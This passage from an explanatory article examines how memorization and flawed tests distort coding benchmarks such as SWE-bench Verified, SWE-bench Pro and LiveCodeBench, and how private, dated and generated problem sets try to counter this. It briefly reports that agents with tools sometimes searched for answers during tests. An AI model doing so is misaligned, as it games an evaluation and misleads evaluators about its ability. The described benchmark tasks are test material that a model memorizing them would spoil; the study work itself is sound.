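- **Gemini 3 Flash** received only the identifier of a Django task. It returned the substance of the issue and the fix, including the altered pattern for valid usernames and the line numbers. An identifier gives no clue to any of this, so the details must have come from training.
- **GPT-5.2** received an identifier and part of a sentence about avoiding a database query when the username is missing. It named the right file and function and wrote the exact condition from the fix, which also covers a missing password. The hint had not mentioned passwords, although a careful programmer might have thought of them.
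- **Claude Opus 4.5** quoted a comment from the astronomy library Astropy word for word, together with the code beneath it. The fix consisted of deleting those lines. They were in the old version of the file, which a model can read during the test anyway, so recalling them would have given Claude less of an advantage.

OpenAI did not publish how many tasks each model could recall. A model that recalls a detail after several rounds of questioning may also fail to use it when asked only to fix a bug. The `edit_only` case is more informative than the probe on this point, because the model used the remembered detail in a solution.

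### How flawed tests reward memory

Memory usually helps strong models less than weak ones, but the Pylint task is an exception. Even the strongest model is unlikely to pass if it hasn't seen the fix, because it would have little reason to choose the name `get_annotation`. Remembering the fix therefore raises its expected score by almost one whole task.

Suppose two models each solve 95% of the 418 tasks in which OpenAI reported no fault. The first solves 10% of the 82 faulty tasks and scores 81.1% overall. The second has memorized more of the original fixes, so it solves 60% of the faulty tasks and scores 89.3%. The second appears eight points better, even though both perform equally well on the tasks with fair tests.

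This effect is small when scores are low. A model that scores 30% still fails hundreds of fair tasks, and most of its progress will come from learning to solve them. Near the top, few fair tasks remain unsolved, so a growing share of any further gain has to come from the faulty ones. Glaese said that at that stage the benchmark partly tested whether an agent could guess the name of a function.

If all 82 faulty tasks could be solved only from memory, the highest score possible without contamination would be 83.6%. The real limit is less certain, because a faulty task isn't always impossible. A model might pick the expected name by following the project's conventions, or fix a neighbouring bug by being thorough. OpenAI had also selected tasks that o3 solved unreliably, so it may have solved some of them occasionally. Watkins thought models had quite possibly already reached the level attainable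 without contamination, but declined to give a figure. According to Latent Space, SWE-bench's original creators put the ceiling between 87% and 95%.

### Measurements by other researchers

Other researchers had found signs of memorization well before OpenAI's announcement. In *The SWE-Bench Illusion*, Liang, Garg and Moghaddam (2025) gave ten models an issue and the project's name, but none of its code, and asked which file needed changing. OpenAI's o3 named a correct file for 76% of the Verified tasks. On comparable tasks from seven other popular Python projects, including NumPy and PyTorch, the best models did so only a little over half the time.

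About a quarter of the issues in both sets mention a file path or an import, but the gap remained after the researchers excluded them. Someone who knows Django well can often guess where a bug is, so familiarity with the benchmark's 12 projects would explain part of the gap. It doesn't so easily explain why the models also did worse on newer issues from the same projects. That result suggests the models had learned something about the particular tasks, unless the bugs in the newer issues happened to be harder to locate.

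In another experiment, Liang and colleagues showed models the code just before each change in the human fix and asked them to continue it. They counted a task as compromised if the model reproduced at least one of the changed passages exactly. The share of compromised tasks ranged from 11.7% for o3-mini to 31.6% for Claude 4 Opus, and rose from 12.1% to 31.6% across successive Claude models. Some matches could be chance, since many fixes change only a few lines and a short line of code often has one obvious form.

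A more recent experiment, *Schrödinger's Code Repository* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2026), changed the repositories as well as the issues. The researchers renamed files, functions and classes, so that Django's `QuerySet`, for example, might become `LedgerSuite`. They also reworded the issues, reordered the code within files and rewrote the code near the bug without changing what it did. The models worked on the disguised version, and the researchers translated the models' edits back so that the original tests could run.

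| Model and tasks | Original | Disguised | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1, Verified | 44.6% | 36.2% | −8.4 |
| GPT-5.4-mini, Verified | 46.8% | 35.6% | −11.2 |
| DeepSeek-v4-Flash, Verified | 72.8% | 66.8% | −6.0 |
| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite, 300 Verified tasks | 56.7% | 42.3% | −14.4 |
| GPT-5.4-mini, 110 newer tasks | 17.3% | 17.3% | 0.0 |

The Gemini model was tested only on the 300 tasks with the strongest signs of recall, which may be why its score fell furthest. When the researchers tested each change separately on the other three models, the new names caused most of the drop, lowering scores by 6.0 to 7.4 points. Rewording the issue lowered scores by at most 2 points.

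Names also help anyone to understand code, so a class called `LedgerSuite` could slow down a programmer who had never seen Django. To rule this out, the researchers disguised 110 tasks created after GPT-5.4-mini's release, and the model's score did not change. But it had solved only 19 of those tasks before they were disguised, so a loss proportional to the one on Verified would have been four or five tasks, which random variation could have hidden.

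The number of actions the model took is better evidence. The disguise increased GPT-5.4-mini's actions by 76% on Verified, compared with 8% on the newer tasks. Most of the extra actions on Verified were searches and reads. In one Django task, the model took 217 actions instead of 37 but submitted the same fix. If the new names had only made the code harder to read, actions should have increased by more than 8% on the newer tasks.

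The same team also measured recall directly. People revealed each issue to a model a little at a time and compared its answers with information it had not been given. For every model tested, they saw evidence of recall on more than 65% of the tasks, though this evidence could be as little as naming an affected file, which the model might have inferred from the issue. On more than 18% of the tasks, the model recalled concrete parts of the fix or the tests.

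### Replies, and the scores since

In April 2026, Anthropic reported that its Claude Mythos Preview had solved 93.9% of the tasks, or about 470, compared with 80.8% for Claude Opus 4.6. Even if Mythos solved all 418 tasks in which OpenAI had reported no fault, it must also have solved at least 51 of the 82 faulty ones. A reader on the programmers' forum Hacker News did a similar calculation and asked whether OpenAI's sample was unrepresentative or Anthropic's score was suspect.

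Anthropic had checked for memorisation in the system card, the report it published with the model. According to a reference page titled *SWE-bench*, a Claude model estimated how likely each solution was to have come from memory, looking for copied code and distinctive comments and ignoring similarities that any competent programmer would produce. Anthropic then removed every problem flagged for any of the models. At its reference threshold, this removed 8% to 15% of the problems and reduced Mythos's lead over Opus 4.6 by no more than 3.5 points. Anthropic concluded that memorisation was not a primary explanation for the improvement.

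The analysis and Mythos's 24-point lead on SWE-bench Pro, a harder successor, are both good evidence that Mythos was a better programmer than Opus 4.6. The analysis is weaker evidence that memorisation didn't inflate Mythos's 93.9% score, because a model that remembers only that a parameter called `edit_only` exists can write the rest of the solution in its own way, leaving little copied text to detect. A pattern mentioned in the summary is also consistent with Mythos having memorised some of the harder problems.

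Ofir Press, one of SWE-bench's creators, agreed on Hacker News that Verified was saturated at 93.9%, but said that developers whose models scored lower still had room to improve. In a later post, Press (2026) rejected the argument that public data makes such benchmarks invalid, pointing out that models score close to 0% when a benchmark first appears. Those low scores show that a model can train on public code without being able to recall the relevant fix, but later models may still be able to recall it, and the rising share of exact matches among the Claude models suggests that some do.

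OpenAI also had a commercial interest in retiring the benchmark. The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark* notes that a contaminated benchmark can make rivals, especially those with open models, look better than they are. But OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as the replacement when, according to Latent Space, even Gemini 3 was ahead of OpenAI's models on it. OpenAI later withdrew that recommendation after estimating that about 30% of Pro's tasks were broken.

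Some developers and evaluators kept using Verified. A Hacker News reader quoted 87.6% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7, and Chen, Yang and colleagues measured the 72.8% for DeepSeek-v4-Flash. Such figures are hard to compare because they also depend on the scaffold, the software through which a model reads files and runs commands. Brand and Denain measured 33% for a DeepSeek model whose developer had reported 57.6% with a different scaffold. A difference between 40% and 90% on Verified still mostly reflects ability, but one between 90% and 93% could come from the scaffold or from a dozen memorized fixes.

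Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page now labels the benchmark "Flawed", though Epoch still runs 484 tasks that work reliably on its systems. Epoch cuts off the model's network access and deletes the repository's history after the date of the issue. If that later history were left in, a model could look up the human fix in the files it was given, without having to remember it.

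## Keeping test problems secret

SWE-bench uses public code, so most of the answers were online before the benchmark existed. A problem setter who wants to keep problems away from models can mark the test files, lock them, rely on a licence, keep the problems private, or use code that nobody has published. The stronger methods require less cooperation from model developers but more trust in whoever holds the test.

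### Canary strings, passwords and licences

A canary string is a unique piece of text, usually a long random identifier, that the setter puts in every test file. A developer who wants to keep the test out of a model's training data searches the data for the string and deletes every document that contains it. Testers can also use the string to detect that a developer didn't do this. Nobody could guess it, so a model that completes the string from its first few characters has almost certainly trained on a document containing it.

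That document may not be a test file, because people also quote canary strings in articles and forum posts. The string protects only the copies that include it, and people who paste a single problem into a blog post usually leave it out. Above all, the method works only if developers run the filter, even though skipping it might raise their scores. The strings failed for BIG-Bench, for example. OpenAI recommends strict filtering for canary strings and password protection for published datasets.

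A password-protected archive can keep test problems out of training data even if the model's developer filters nothing. A web crawler may download the archive but can't read it, and the setter can print the password beside the link for human users. The protection ends when one of those users unpacks the archive and uploads the contents somewhere else. A password also doesn't stop a developer who decides to open the file.

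Copyleft licences such as the GPL let anyone use and change a program, but whoever distributes a modified version must release its source code on the same terms. *SWE-Bench Pro* (Deng, Da and colleagues, 2025), a successor to SWE-bench, takes all its public tasks from copyleft projects. The team at Scale AI, a company that supplies training data and evaluations, expected the legal risk to keep such code out of commercial training data.

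Readers on Hacker News doubted that AI companies respected licences, and one noted that licences would not matter if courts found training to be fair use. A commenter who claimed to have worked on the question at Google replied that the company avoided restrictively licensed code as well as it could. One of the benchmark's creators called the licence a "best attempt" and said that only the private code offered true decontamination.

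OpenAI questioned models about SWE-bench Pro as it had about SWE-bench Verified. It found some contamination, but the cases were much rarer and milder, and no model reproduced a complete fix. The licence may partly explain this. But the average fix in SWE-bench Pro also changes 107 lines across four files, which is much harder to reproduce from memory than the one- or two-line fixes in about a third of the Verified tasks.

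### Private sets and who sees them

A held-out set consists of test problems kept from the public, and ideally from model developers. It is most useful alongside a published set of the same kind. If a model does much better on the published problems, its developer has probably trained it on them or on close imitations. A held-out set can expose narrow gains like those in JetBrains Research's *The Benchmark Meaning Gap* (2026), where models improved dramatically on the benchmark tasks they had trained on, but often not on other benchmarks or on slightly different tasks from the same codebase.

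Somebody still has to hold the problems, run the models and report the scores honestly. This led to a dispute over FrontierMath, Epoch AI's collection of very hard mathematics problems. In December 2024, OpenAI announced that its o3 model had solved about a quarter of them. Epoch disclosed only after that announcement that OpenAI had funded the benchmark, which some of the mathematicians who wrote the problems had not known.

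In January 2025, Tamay Besiroglu, then Epoch's associate director, wrote that OpenAI had access to a large fraction of the problems and solutions but had agreed verbally not to train on them. Epoch's contract had barred it from disclosing the partnership until around the launch of o3, and Besiroglu said Epoch should have negotiated harder to be open with contributors. Epoch also created a held-out set of about 50 problems whose solutions it did not give to OpenAI.

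OpenAI's access to the problems doesn't show that it trained on them. But a developer can benefit from a private test without training on it, for example by trying several versions of a model and releasing the one that scores best.

Secrecy did not keep FrontierMath difficult either. When Epoch launched Tier 4, the hardest part, in July 2025, the best model solved about 5% of it. The Chinese outlet QbitAI reported in September 2026 that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6% on a revised version and that Epoch had declared the tier saturated.

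Even an honest evaluator exposes secret problems when testing most of the leading models, because these run only on servers controlled by their developers or cloud partners, and every problem has to be sent there. If the model works as an agent, the contents of each file it opens are sent too. The provider then has the task, much of the relevant code and the model's attempted solution, though not the hidden tests or the official fix. It may have promised not to train on customers' data, but the evaluator can't check whether it keeps that promise. Deng and colleagues avoided this risk for open-weight models, which anyone can download, by running them on hardware they controlled.

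### SWE-bench Pro's three parts

SWE-bench Pro has 1,865 tasks from 41 codebases. Scale AI divides them according to who may see them, as described in Scale Labs' *SWE-Bench Pro*:

| Part | Tasks | Source | What Scale publishes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public | 731 | 11 copyleft projects | Tasks, solutions and scores |
| Held-out | 858 | 12 other copyleft projects | Nothing |
| Commercial | 276 | 18 codebases bought from startups | Scores only |

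In the held-out part, Scale hides only its choice of tasks and the descriptions its staff wrote. The projects themselves are public, so a model may have trained on both the code and the fixes. The held-out part can therefore detect a model tuned to the public part, but not one that has memorized the held-out projects.

The code in the commercial part is private too, so Scale has to trust the startups and everyone who has worked for them to keep it secret. Their engineers may also have sent some of the code to an AI coding assistant while writing it.

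Each task comes from two consecutive saved versions of a project, where the later version fixes a bug or adds a feature. To avoid unstated naming requirements like the one in SWE-bench Verified's Pylint task, Scale had people rewrite the descriptions, list the requirements and, where necessary, give the names that the tests use. When Deng and colleagues left out the requirements and names, GPT-5's score fell from 25.9% to 8.4% and Claude Opus 4.1's from 22.7% to 8.2%.

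The next table compares the public and commercial parts. The 2025 figures are from the benchmark's launch, when Scale limited the public runs to 50 steps and $2 per task. The 2026 figures are from Scale's leaderboards. Morph, a vendor of coding tools, copied the commercial ones in September in its *SWE-bench Pro* (2026).

| Model | Public | Commercial | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (high), 2025 | 25.9% | 15.7% | −10.2 |
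| Claude Opus 4.1, 2025 | 22.7% | 17.8% | −4.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4, 2025 | 17.6% | 9.1% | −8.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview, 2025 | 13.5% | 10.1% | −3.4 |
| Muse Spark 1.1, 2026 | 61.5% | 51.5% | −10.0 |
| GPT-5.4 (xHigh), 2026 | 59.1% | 43.4% | −15.7 |
| Muse Spark, 2026 | 55.0% | 44.7% | −10.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, 2026 | 51.9% | 47.1% | −4.8 |

Some published comparisons make the gap look much larger. Morph reports that Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 42.7% to 9.1%, but the 42.7% comes from public runs that allowed up to 250 steps and had no cost limit. Under the launch limits, the model solved 17.6% of the public tasks.

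Scale Labs presents the lower commercial scores as a more realistic measure of how well models generalize. That is plausible, but startup code might also be harder to work on. Models solved fewer than 10% of the tasks in some public projects, while some models solved more than half in others, so two groups of projects can differ by ten points without any contamination. The held-out scores, which Scale keeps off its leaderboards, would help, because a model that did equally well on the public and held-out parts would probably not have been tuned to the public tasks.

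The change in ranking is harder to explain by difficulty alone. GPT-5.4 leads Claude Opus 4.6 by 7.2 points on the public tasks and trails it by 3.7 on the commercial ones. But each commercial score has a margin of error of about six points, so the two models' order on those tasks could be due to chance.

The strongest current models don't appear on either of Scale's leaderboards. OpenAI reports that the best score on the public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. Morph lists 89.9% for Claude Opus 5.5, a figure reported by the model's developer.

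Scores also depend on the scaffold, as they do on Verified. *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*, from the Center for AI Safety, reports that GPT-5.4 nano scored 37.4% with a plain command line and 52.1% with OpenAI's software. There are no commercial results for the newest models, so the 2026 gaps in the table are a poor guide to how far a score near 90% would fall on private code.

### Audits of the public tasks

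The day after OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro in February 2026, the LessWrong forum essay *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse* reported an audit of 100 randomly chosen public tasks from the benchmark. The audit relied partly on Claude's analysis. The most common fault was lenient tests, some of which barely checked the requested feature.

In one task, the tests required a wrong answer. Flipt, an open-source program, had an operator that should have returned true when a value was missing from a list, but it behaved like the operator that checks whether a value is in the list. The project later corrected this, but the benchmark uses the older tests. They require the operator to return false when it checks whether 3 is absent from a list containing 5, 3.14159 and 4, so an agent that implements the operator correctly fails.

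In May, Datacurve published an audit of SWE-bench Pro while introducing a competing benchmark, DeepSWE. The audit reported 8% false positives (wrong solutions that passed) and 25% false negatives (correct solutions that failed). According to VentureBeat's *DeepSWE blows up the AI coding leaderboard, crowns GPT-5.5*, SWE-bench Pro's verdict was wrong in roughly a third of the trials reviewed.

If both percentages are shares of all trials, they add up to 33% and the two accounts agree. In that case, the tests understated the agents' success in Datacurve's sample by 17 percentage points. If 25% is instead the share of correct solutions that failed the tests, the overall error rate can't be above 25%.

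OpenAI's audit in July covered all 731 public tasks. An automated filter checked the instructions, tests and model attempts, and flagged 286 tasks as possibly faulty. AI agents then investigated each flagged task in its codebase, and a researcher reviewed their findings and judged 200 tasks broken, or 27.4% of the public tasks. Five software engineers also reviewed each flagged task, and this review judged 249 broken, or 34.1%. The other 445 tasks didn't get this closer review, so faults in them could have gone unnoticed.

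As with Mythos on Verified, the best model must have passed some of the broken tasks. Its score of 80.3% implies that it passed at least 56, even by the lower count of broken tasks. This is possible because lenient tests accept incomplete work.

In September, Scale released a second version of the public part, with 642 tasks. Morph reports that the official solutions pass the tests for all of them. An official solution can also pass lenient tests, or tests like Flipt's, so this result alone doesn't rule them out.

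All these audits required reading the tasks. Scale built the commercial tasks in much the same way, but outsiders can't inspect them. If 30% of those were also broken, that would be about 83 tasks, and nobody outside Scale could identify them or notice if they lowered one model's score more than another's. Errors in a secret test are therefore likely to last longer. Differences in test quality could also explain part of the gap between public and commercial scores.

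The DeepSWE benchmark keeps only its solutions out of public code. According to Epoch AI, Datacurve wrote the 113 tasks from scratch, using 91 open-source projects, and never submitted the solutions to those projects. A model may therefore have been trained on the projects' code without having seen the solutions. *Agentic Tests Beyond the Bug Hunt* reports that the evaluation firm Artificial Analysis has replaced SWE-bench Pro with DeepSWE in its rankings.

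### JetBrains' test on its own code

JetBrains, which makes programming tools and created the language Kotlin, can test agents on code it has never released. *The Kotlin Benchmark* describes the second version of its benchmark, which has 70 tasks from 25 public repositories and 30 from the company's private repositories. Most are bug fixes or refactoring that require changes to several files. JetBrains tested 13 combinations of model and agent software, ran each three times on every task, and allowed 30 minutes per attempt.

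JetBrains, in its preliminary runs, and CAIS, on SWE-bench Pro, found that agents with tools sometimes looked for answers during a test. JetBrains therefore cut off network access for the open-source tasks and hid each project's history. It left the network on for the private tasks, whose solutions had never been published.

JetBrains (2026) gives overall results as of 20 November, with Claude Opus 5.5 in first place at 75.3%. The scores for private code come from *Думали, чем дороже ИИ, тем лучше он пишет код?* (Antipov, 2026), a report on the Russian news site SecurityLab. The report also gives open-source scores for the two Claude models. The other two open-source scores in the table follow from the overall and private ones.

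| Model | Open-source tasks | Private tasks | All tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 86.2% | 44.4% | 73.7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 84.8% | 53.3% | 75.3% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 71.4% | 58.9% | 67.7% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 63.8% | 60.0% | 62.7% |

These four models rank in the opposite order on private code. Their private scores correspond to 40, 48, 53 and 54 successes in 90 attempts, so Gemini beat DeepSeek by one success. The sampling error on a score near 60% is between about 5 and 9 points, depending on how often a model's three attempts at a task have the same result. The private ranking is therefore uncertain, but Fable's 42-point drop is much too large to be due to chance.

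The cause of the drop is less clear. All the private tasks concern backend code, which runs on servers, but only 20 of the 70 open-source tasks do. Backend work might suit some models better than others, whereas if the private tasks were simply harder, Gemini should have lost more than four points.

According to Antipov, the JetBrains researchers think some models may have done better on the open-source projects because their training data included the code. They plan to check whether models reproduced memorized fixes. The time limit may also have affected the comparison. Gemini took 21 minutes per task on average, so some attempts may have run out of time, and the table doesn't show whether that happened more often on open-source code.

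JetBrains also has a stake in the results because it makes Junie, one of the 13 agent setups it tested. Junie's developers work for the same company as the people who hold the private tasks. JetBrains ranked Junie fifth overall, so the test doesn't appear designed to favor it, but outsiders can't check the private results.

### Why private sets wear out

Private tasks are expensive to produce, so the sets tend to be small. OpenAI recommends that experts write tests privately and trained reviewers grade the answers, but concedes that this takes a lot of resources. With only 30 private tasks, JetBrains can detect a collapse like Fable's but can't reliably rank models that score a few points apart. Even Scale's 276 commercial tasks leave margins of error of about six points.

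A small set of tasks is also used repeatedly. Morph's copy of the commercial leaderboard lists 14 models, all closed, including five from OpenAI and four from Anthropic. If each model attempted every task once, there would be 3,864 attempts, almost all of them probably on servers that Scale does not control. A provider could try to identify the tasks by looking for the same unusual code each time Scale tested a new model. Nothing public suggests that any provider has done this, but an evaluator would be unlikely to notice.

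Publishing the tasks would let outsiders check the grading, but it would also expose the tasks to contamination. The SWE-bench Pro creator who posted on Hacker News said the commercial tasks would become vulnerable as soon as Scale released them, though the company's agreements with the startups prevent it from doing so. A setter with the necessary rights could publish private tasks after retiring them, which would let others check old scores, but would then need new tasks to replace them.

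## Using new and generated problems

Private test sets become less reliable over time because evaluators have to reuse them. Evaluators can instead test each model on problems written after its training data ended. Contest sites publish new problems every week, and there is little harm in these becoming training data afterwards, because later models can be tested on newer ones.

### Scoring models on dated problems

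*LiveCodeBench* (Jain, Han and colleagues, 2025) describes a rolling benchmark, created in 2024, that applies this idea. A program collects problems from the contest sites LeetCode, AtCoder and Codeforces and labels each with its contest date. The evaluator then scores a model only on problems published after its training cutoff. If the developer hasn't announced a cutoff, the evaluator uses the model's release date, which is safer but excludes some usable problems.

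Because the collection is automatic, the team left out anything that a simple program can't grade, such as problems with several correct answers. It also left out most Codeforces problems, since the models of the time would all have scored close to zero on them. This left 612 problems from May 2023 to August 2024, with an average of more than 18 tests each.

Several models did much worse on LeetCode problems published after their training cutoff or release. DeepSeek's 33-billion-parameter base coding model solved about 60% of the problems from May 2023 and almost none from September, when DeepSeek released it. Codestral, from the French company Mistral, scored 36.5% on problems up to January 2024 and 28.3% on later ones. GPT-4o's score also dropped around its cutoff. On AtCoder problems, however, all the models' scores stayed fairly level. Many people practice on LeetCode for job interviews,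 so more of its solutions may have circulated, but the team did not test this.

The new problems also showed that some models had become too specialized in HumanEval. A DeepSeek model with 1.3 billion parameters scored 60% on an extended version of HumanEval but 26% on LiveCodeBench's easy problems. DeepSeek's 33-billion-parameter model was 4.3 points behind GPT-4 Turbo on the extended HumanEval and 16.2 points behind on LiveCodeBench as a whole. Harder problems could account for part of the wider gap, but they would not explain why the fine-tuned open models fell behind so much more than the others.

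A rolling benchmark works only while somebody keeps adding problems and evaluators use the additions. *USA* (2026), a paper on training language agents, uses a LiveCodeBench release whose 1,055 problems end in April 2025. It takes problems from a recent part of the release's date range, but even the newest was 17 months old when the paper came out in September 2026. GPT-6.2 Astra's training cutoff is in May 2026, so every problem in that release predates it.

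### How many problems a window needs

Restricting a test to recent problems makes the sample smaller. If a model can solve a share p of all problems of a certain kind, its score on n randomly chosen ones has a standard error of

√(p(1 − p) / n)

For p = 0.5 and n = 50, the standard error is 7.1 percentage points, so a model with a true rate of 50% will usually score between 36% and 64%. The standard error of the difference between scores on two such windows is √2 times as large, or 10 points. A model equally good at the problems in both windows would therefore show a gap of more than 10 points about one time in three.

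Jain and colleagues plotted LeetCode scores in two-month windows of about 40 problems each. The fall from 60% to almost nothing is much too large to be due to chance, even in a single month's problems. Codestral's 8.2-point drop could more easily be due to chance. Assuming the problems were spread evenly over the period, the drop is about 2.2 standard errors if the scores cover all three sites, but only 1.6 if they cover LeetCode alone.

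Detecting a true 10-point drop four times out of five would take about 390 problems in each window. At LiveCodeBench's original rate of about 38 problems a month, collecting that many after a model's cutoff would take about ten months, and the developer may well have released a successor by then. Running the model more times on the same problems doesn't solve this. LiveCodeBench generated ten programs per problem, which reduces the effect of the model's randomness but not the effect of which problems happened to appear.

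Two models can be compared more precisely when they attempt the same problems. If both solve 20 of 50 problems, both fail 20, the first alone solves seven and the second alone solves three, their scores are 54% and 46%. The standard error of the difference is about 6 points, compared with 10 if each model had attempted a different set of 50, because a problem that is hard for one model tends to be hard for the other. A short window of new problems is therefore better suited to ranking two models than to showing that one of them has seen older problems. For a fair ranking, the window has to start after the later of the two models' training cutoffs.

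### LiveCodeBench Pro and its hard problems

Zheng, Cheng and colleagues (2025) built *LiveCodeBench Pro* from the kind of problem the first benchmark had avoided. At launch it had 584 problems from Codeforces, the ICPC and the International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI), a contest for school students. The team collected each problem during its contest, before solutions appeared online. They left out LeetCode problems because they considered them easier and more prone to contamination.

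The benchmark groups problems by their Codeforces rating. A contestant with the same rating as a problem has an even chance of solving it. Easy problems are rated up to 2000, medium ones up to 3000, and hard ones above 3000. More than 99.9% of participants cannot solve the hard ones.

None of the models in the launch results solved a single hard problem. The best, OpenAI's o4-mini-high, solved 83.1% of the easy problems and 53.5% of the medium ones, while Gemini 2.5 Pro solved 70.4% and 25.4%. All the published percentages are multiples of 1/71, so the easy and medium groups probably contained 71 scored problems each. The standard error of the 53.5% is then about 6 points, much less than the gap between the two models on medium problems. The scores of zero are also uncertain. For example, a model that solves none of 30 problems could still have a true success rate as high as 10%.

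The models did best when they could use a standard technique or a long piece of familiar code. They did worst on what Zheng and colleagues call observation-heavy problems, where the program is short once the solver has noticed the right fact. Most models had ratings below 1500 on games and several other observation-heavy types. The game in E2, from the November 2026 Codeforces round, also depends on noticing one principle, but by then two of three models could solve it.

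Overall scores on LiveCodeBench Pro are now high. In September 2026, Ginsburg and colleagues at NVIDIA reported a pass@1 of 83.8% for the Chinese model GLM 5.2, averaged over eight runs. This score can't be compared with the 2025 zeros on hard problems, because it covers easy, medium and hard problems together. The original 584 problems had an average rating of 1827, with a standard deviation of 822. If the ratings followed a bell curve, only about 8% of the problems would be hard, and a model could score above 90% without solving any of them.

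The 83.8% may not be a score on new problems either. NVIDIA kept LiveCodeBench Pro out of its own training data, but it didn't control the training data for GLM 5.2, which came out about a year after the first 584 problems.

### Making new versions of old problems

Good problems take skilled people a long time to write, so evaluators also alter existing ones. How much this helps depends on what they change. Zheng and colleagues discuss a Codeforces game that illustrates this. Alice and Bob take turns on a row of up to 500,000 red and blue cells. Alice paints two neighboring cells white, at least one of which must be red, and Bob does the same with blue. Whoever cannot move loses.

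If there are more cells of one color, that color's player wins. If the numbers are equal, the result depends only on the lengths of the stretches in which the colors alternate. A contestant can compute a value for each short stretch by brute force, then notice that the values repeat every 34 cells from a length of about 100. A program that uses this pattern takes fewer than twenty lines.

The simplest change is to use different numbers and names. This defeats a model that has memorized the final answer, which is a danger with Project Euler's numerical answers. It adds little when hidden tests grade a program, because the program already has to work for many rows. But changing the limits can alter the task. If the row had at most 300 cells, a slow program could compute every value directly and would not need the repeating pattern.

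Rewriting the story, as Xue and colleagues did with LiveCodeBench problems, tests whether a model recognizes the text. For example, the players could become gardeners pulling up pairs of tulips. A model that recognizes the same game in the new story can still use the number 34 from memory, so rewriting controls for memory of the wording but not of the method.

A generator program can also change the rules. It could choose how many cells a move covers and whether the player who cannot move wins or loses, then print a new problem for each combination. A solver could no longer rely on a remembered 34 and would have to analyze each version. The setter needs a program that gives correct answers for every version, but it can be slow and handle only short rows. Some versions may be trivial or far too hard.

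Models can also learn a generator's template. A developer with the generator, or enough of its output, can produce as many training examples as they like. A model trained on thousands of these games could learn to compute the short rows, look for a repeating pattern and extend it, without getting better at other kinds of games. In a real example, Spiesberger and colleagues trained Olmo 3 on half of the MuSR murder mysteries, which were generated partly automatically, and its score on the other half also rose sharply.

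Generated benchmarks can also make scores look more precise than they are. Suppose a program produces 1,000 problems from 10 templates, 100 from each. If a model solves half of them, the formula above gives a standard error of 1.6 points. But if the model either solves every problem from a template or none, the test has really sampled only 10 things, and the standard error is 15.8 points. Most cases lie in between. With m problems per template and a correlation r between results on the same template, the effective number of problems is

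N / (1 + (m − 1)r)

If the correlation between results on problems from the same template is r = 0.5, the 1,000 problems give about as much information as 20 independent ones, and the score has a standard error of 11 points. Adding templates would reduce that error much more than generating more problems from the same ones.

Language models might be able to supply more varied templates. In *AI in Algorithmic Thinking*, Tabesh and Saghafian (2026) propose a system that would use language models to generate multiple-choice puzzles, but they give no evidence that the puzzles would be new to other models.

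### Live contests up to 2025

A live contest is the cleanest test of this kind. The problems are secret until it starts and the system must submit its answers before solutions circulate, so evaluators don't have to rely on a developer's stated training cutoff.

Replaying old contests doesn't show how a model would have done when the problems were new, because they were already public before the test. *Humanity's Last Code Exam* (2025) compared models' scores on past problems from the IOI and the ICPC World Finals, the championship for university teams, with the medal thresholds from those contests. Gemini 2.5 Pro would have won five bronze medals and one silver at the IOI.

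OpenAI and Google took part in a live test at the ICPC World Finals in Baku in September 2025. Teams of three had five hours to solve twelve problems, with no partial credit. According to the final ICPC (2025) scoreboard, the winning team, from St. Petersburg State University, solved all but problem C. The Decoder's *OpenAI outperforms humans and Google at the world's top collegiate programming contest* reports that OpenAI's system solved all twelve and Google's Gemini 2.5 Deep Think solved ten.

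OpenAI's researchers, quoted by Willison (2025), said they had used general-purpose models without training any specifically for the ICPC. GPT-5 and an experimental model wrote the solutions, and the experimental model chose which ones to submit. The first submission was correct on eleven problems, but the hardest problem took nine submissions. The models could run code but had no internet access. A Codeforces user commenting on jonathanirvings's blog asked how the ICPC had overseen the run.

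The same commenter wrote that OpenAI's system had finished behind five people at the 2025 IOI, and suspected that ICPC problems happened to suit AI. The next World Finals could test that suspicion, but they haven't been held yet. Dubai Media Office's *Dubai to host landmark 50th anniversary edition of the ICPC* announced them for 15 to 20 November 2026, but ICPC now lists them for 4 to 9 April 2027.

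### The 2026 informatics olympiad

The 2026 IOI, held in August, had nearly 400 contestants. Xu Qiwen of China won with 498.27 points, according to People's Daily Online's *China wins 3 golds, 1 silver at informatics Olympiad* (2026). Ginsburg and his colleagues ran NVIDIA's system on the same six problems during the contest, before the problems became public. It scored 535.4 out of 600, above the gold medal threshold of 361.12.

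The system worked under the same limits as the contestants. It had two five-hour sessions with three problems each, could run code locally and had no internet access. It could submit up to 50 programs per problem, at most one a minute. Each problem is worth 100 points, divided among subtasks with different restrictions on the input.

The team had fine-tuned NVIDIA's Nemotron-3-Ultra on worked solutions to older contest problems, written by GLM 5.2. A procedure called GenCorrect then turned the model's many attempts into a few submissions, repeating four steps:

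1. **Generate.** The model writes up to 200 programs for a problem, and the system compiles them.
2. **Select.** The system discards programs that don't compile and picks ten that differ as much as possible. It starts with one program and keeps adding the one least similar to those already chosen. It then groups the remaining programs around these ten and takes the most complete-looking program from each group.
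3. **Submit.** The ten programs go to the contest judge, which returns a score for each subtask.
4. **Refine.** The model receives some of the earlier programs, their scores and the best score so far on each subtask. It chooses a subtask where points are still missing and writes new programs for it.

Five rounds of ten submissions use up the limit of 50. For the last round of the live run, the team increased the number of candidate programs to 1,000 per problem. The model also wrote programs that generated 100 test inputs, and a script that ranked the candidates by their results on those inputs. Only the top ten went to the judge. In total, the system could write up to 1,800 candidate programs per problem.

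The loop accounts for much of the system's strength. In an earlier test on the 2025 IOI problems, a version of the model trained on another model's solutions averaged 304 points with one attempt. With GenCorrect it averaged 344 after the first round and 502 after the fifth, above that year's gold threshold of 438.3. On the 2025 ICPC problems, where the judge reports only whether a program is correct, the same version went from 9.0 problems solved to 9.6 and stopped improving after two rounds. The researchers think the IOI's subtask scores give the model more feedback.

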